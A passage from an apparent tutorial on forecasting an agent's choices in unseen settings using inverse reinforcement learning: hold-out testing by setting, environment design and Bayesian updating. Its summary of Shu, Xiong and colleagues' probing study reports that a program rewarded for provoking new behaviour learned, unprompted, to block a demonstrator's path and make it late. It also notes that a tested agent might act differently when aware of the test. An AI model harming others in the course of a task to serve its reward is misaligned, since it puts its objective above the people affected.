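The most direct check is to hold out whole settings from the fitting and test the model on them. Testing on a random share of the observations makes a model look better than it is. If the forecaster fits the models of the walker to 80 trips from each layout and tests them on the other 20, the test trips come from the same two layouts as the fitted ones. The three cost curves would all get the same score, and so would a table containing only the two café shares.

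Learning local quirks also improves a model's score on a random test. Suppose every district has some feature that the map leaves out, such as a queue at a toll booth. This makes the model's forecast for a bridge typically wrong by 8 percentage points in a district missing from its training data. After training on some trips from that district, the model adjusts for the queue and the error falls to 1 point. A random test would show the 1-point error, but the employer who moves the delivery driver south should expect an error of 8 points.

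In a test by setting, the number of settings matters more than the number of trips. If a model's true failure rate were 45 per cent, it would still forecast well in all five of five test districts about one time in twenty, so passing all five can't rule out a rate nearly that high. After 20 successes out of 20, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 14 per cent. These figures assume that the new district resembles a random draw from the same group as the tested ones.

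A target outside the recorded range needs a harder test. If the records cover cafés up to three blocks further away and the new café is four blocks further, the forecaster should fit the model to the shorter recorded distances and test it on the longest, because predicting for the new café also means going beyond the distances used to fit the model.

### Which setting to observe next

If the well-fitting models disagree, the forecaster may be able to observe the agent in another setting before making the forecast. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call the choice of such settings *environment design*. A setting is useful if the candidate models predict clearly different behaviour there and their differences also affect the target forecast.

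The forecaster might be able to watch the walker in a layout where the café is three or four blocks away and the shop is one block away. The three cost curves give these forecasts.

| Distance to the café | Logarithm | Equal cost per block | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | 70% | 69% | 65% |
| 4 blocks | 69% | 64% | 53% |
| 5 blocks (new district) | 67% | 59% | 38% |

The forecaster would need nearly 900 trips at three blocks, but only about 90 at four, to tell a penalty that is the same for each block from one that grows with the square of the number of blocks.

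A longer distance also reduces the sampling error. If every block does carry the same penalty, 100 trips from layout B and 100 from the four-block layout give the forecast a standard error of 0.29 instead of 1.15. The interval shrinks from 13–93 per cent to 45–71 per cent. The forecaster would need about sixteen times as many trips to get the same precision from layouts A and B.

Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a program to create informative situations. In one task, a simulated demonstrator walked through the nearest gap in a wall. The gap was always at the left-hand end, so a program that only watched saw the same path every time. The probing program could remove a block to make a new gap and see whether the demonstrator changed its route. It earned a reward whenever its internal summary of the demonstrator changed, so it learned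 to cause new behaviour.

The researchers trained each program on one fixed layout or, in a sorting task, on one list of numbers. They then tested it on new layouts or lists without any probing. The table shows how often a program completed the task when it acted on what it had learned about the demonstrator.

| Task | Watching only | Random interference | Learned probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a gap | 11% | 13% | 71% |
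| Finding tools and doors in a maze | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Putting two coloured blocks together | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Sorting a list of numbers | 0% | 80% | 82% |

Shu and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how accurately the programs predicted the demonstrator's actions. In the sorting task, random changes worked almost as well as learned ones, but two other rules for choosing changes led to success only 39 and 56 per cent of the time. In the other three tasks, learned changes worked much better than random ones. These programs learned a policy and did not infer a reward, so varied settings can help even a kind of clone.

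The probing program also got in the demonstrator's way, though nobody had told it to, because blocking a path is an effective way to make someone change plans. As a result, the demonstrator finished its tasks less often within the time limit. A forecaster who closed roads to learn about the delivery driver would likewise make her late. Shu and colleagues also assumed that the demonstrator always revealed its true aims, but a driver who knew about the test might behave differently. It is often cheaper and fairer to search the records for days when roadworks or a closed shop had already changed the setting.

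### The first observations in the new setting

A few trips in the new district can be worth more than a long record from elsewhere. With 100 trips each from layouts A and B, the forecast for the walker's new district is so uncertain that all 200 trips together carry about as much information as three trips in the district itself. (If the second layout had been the four-block one, the 200 trips would be worth about 50.)

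Suppose she chooses the café on 8 of her first 20 trips there. The forecaster averages the log-odds of the old forecast and the new share, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error. The new trips receive most of the weight because their standard error, 0.46, is smaller than the old forecast's. The forecast falls from 59 to about 42 per cent, and its interval narrows from 13–93 per cent to 24–63 per cent.

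The same 20 trips can help choose between models. If the forecaster had exact records from the old layouts and thought the three cost curves equally likely before these trips, Bayes' rule would now give the square a probability of 77 per cent, the equal cost per block 19 per cent and the logarithm 4 per cent. This would also change the forecasts for other districts, whereas simply recording a share of 40 per cent for this one would not. But an agent's first trips may reflect ignorance of the area, so the forecaster should check whether the agent's choices change as she gets to know it.

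### A checklist

| Warning sign | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The forecast multiplies old estimates by large numbers | Small sampling errors become large ones |
| The range narrows sharply after one added assumption | The forecast will be wrong if that assumption is false |
| Models that fit equally well give different forecasts | The records do not settle the form or weights of the reward |
| The forecast moves when the distribution of hidden influences changes | Precision comes from a convenient formula |
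| The average reward gives back the old policy | Nothing in the model separates the agent's goals from its past actions |
| All the test observations come from settings used in the fitting | The model may have learned local quirks |
| Early choices in the new setting fall outside the forecast range | The planner, the beliefs or the list of features is wrong |
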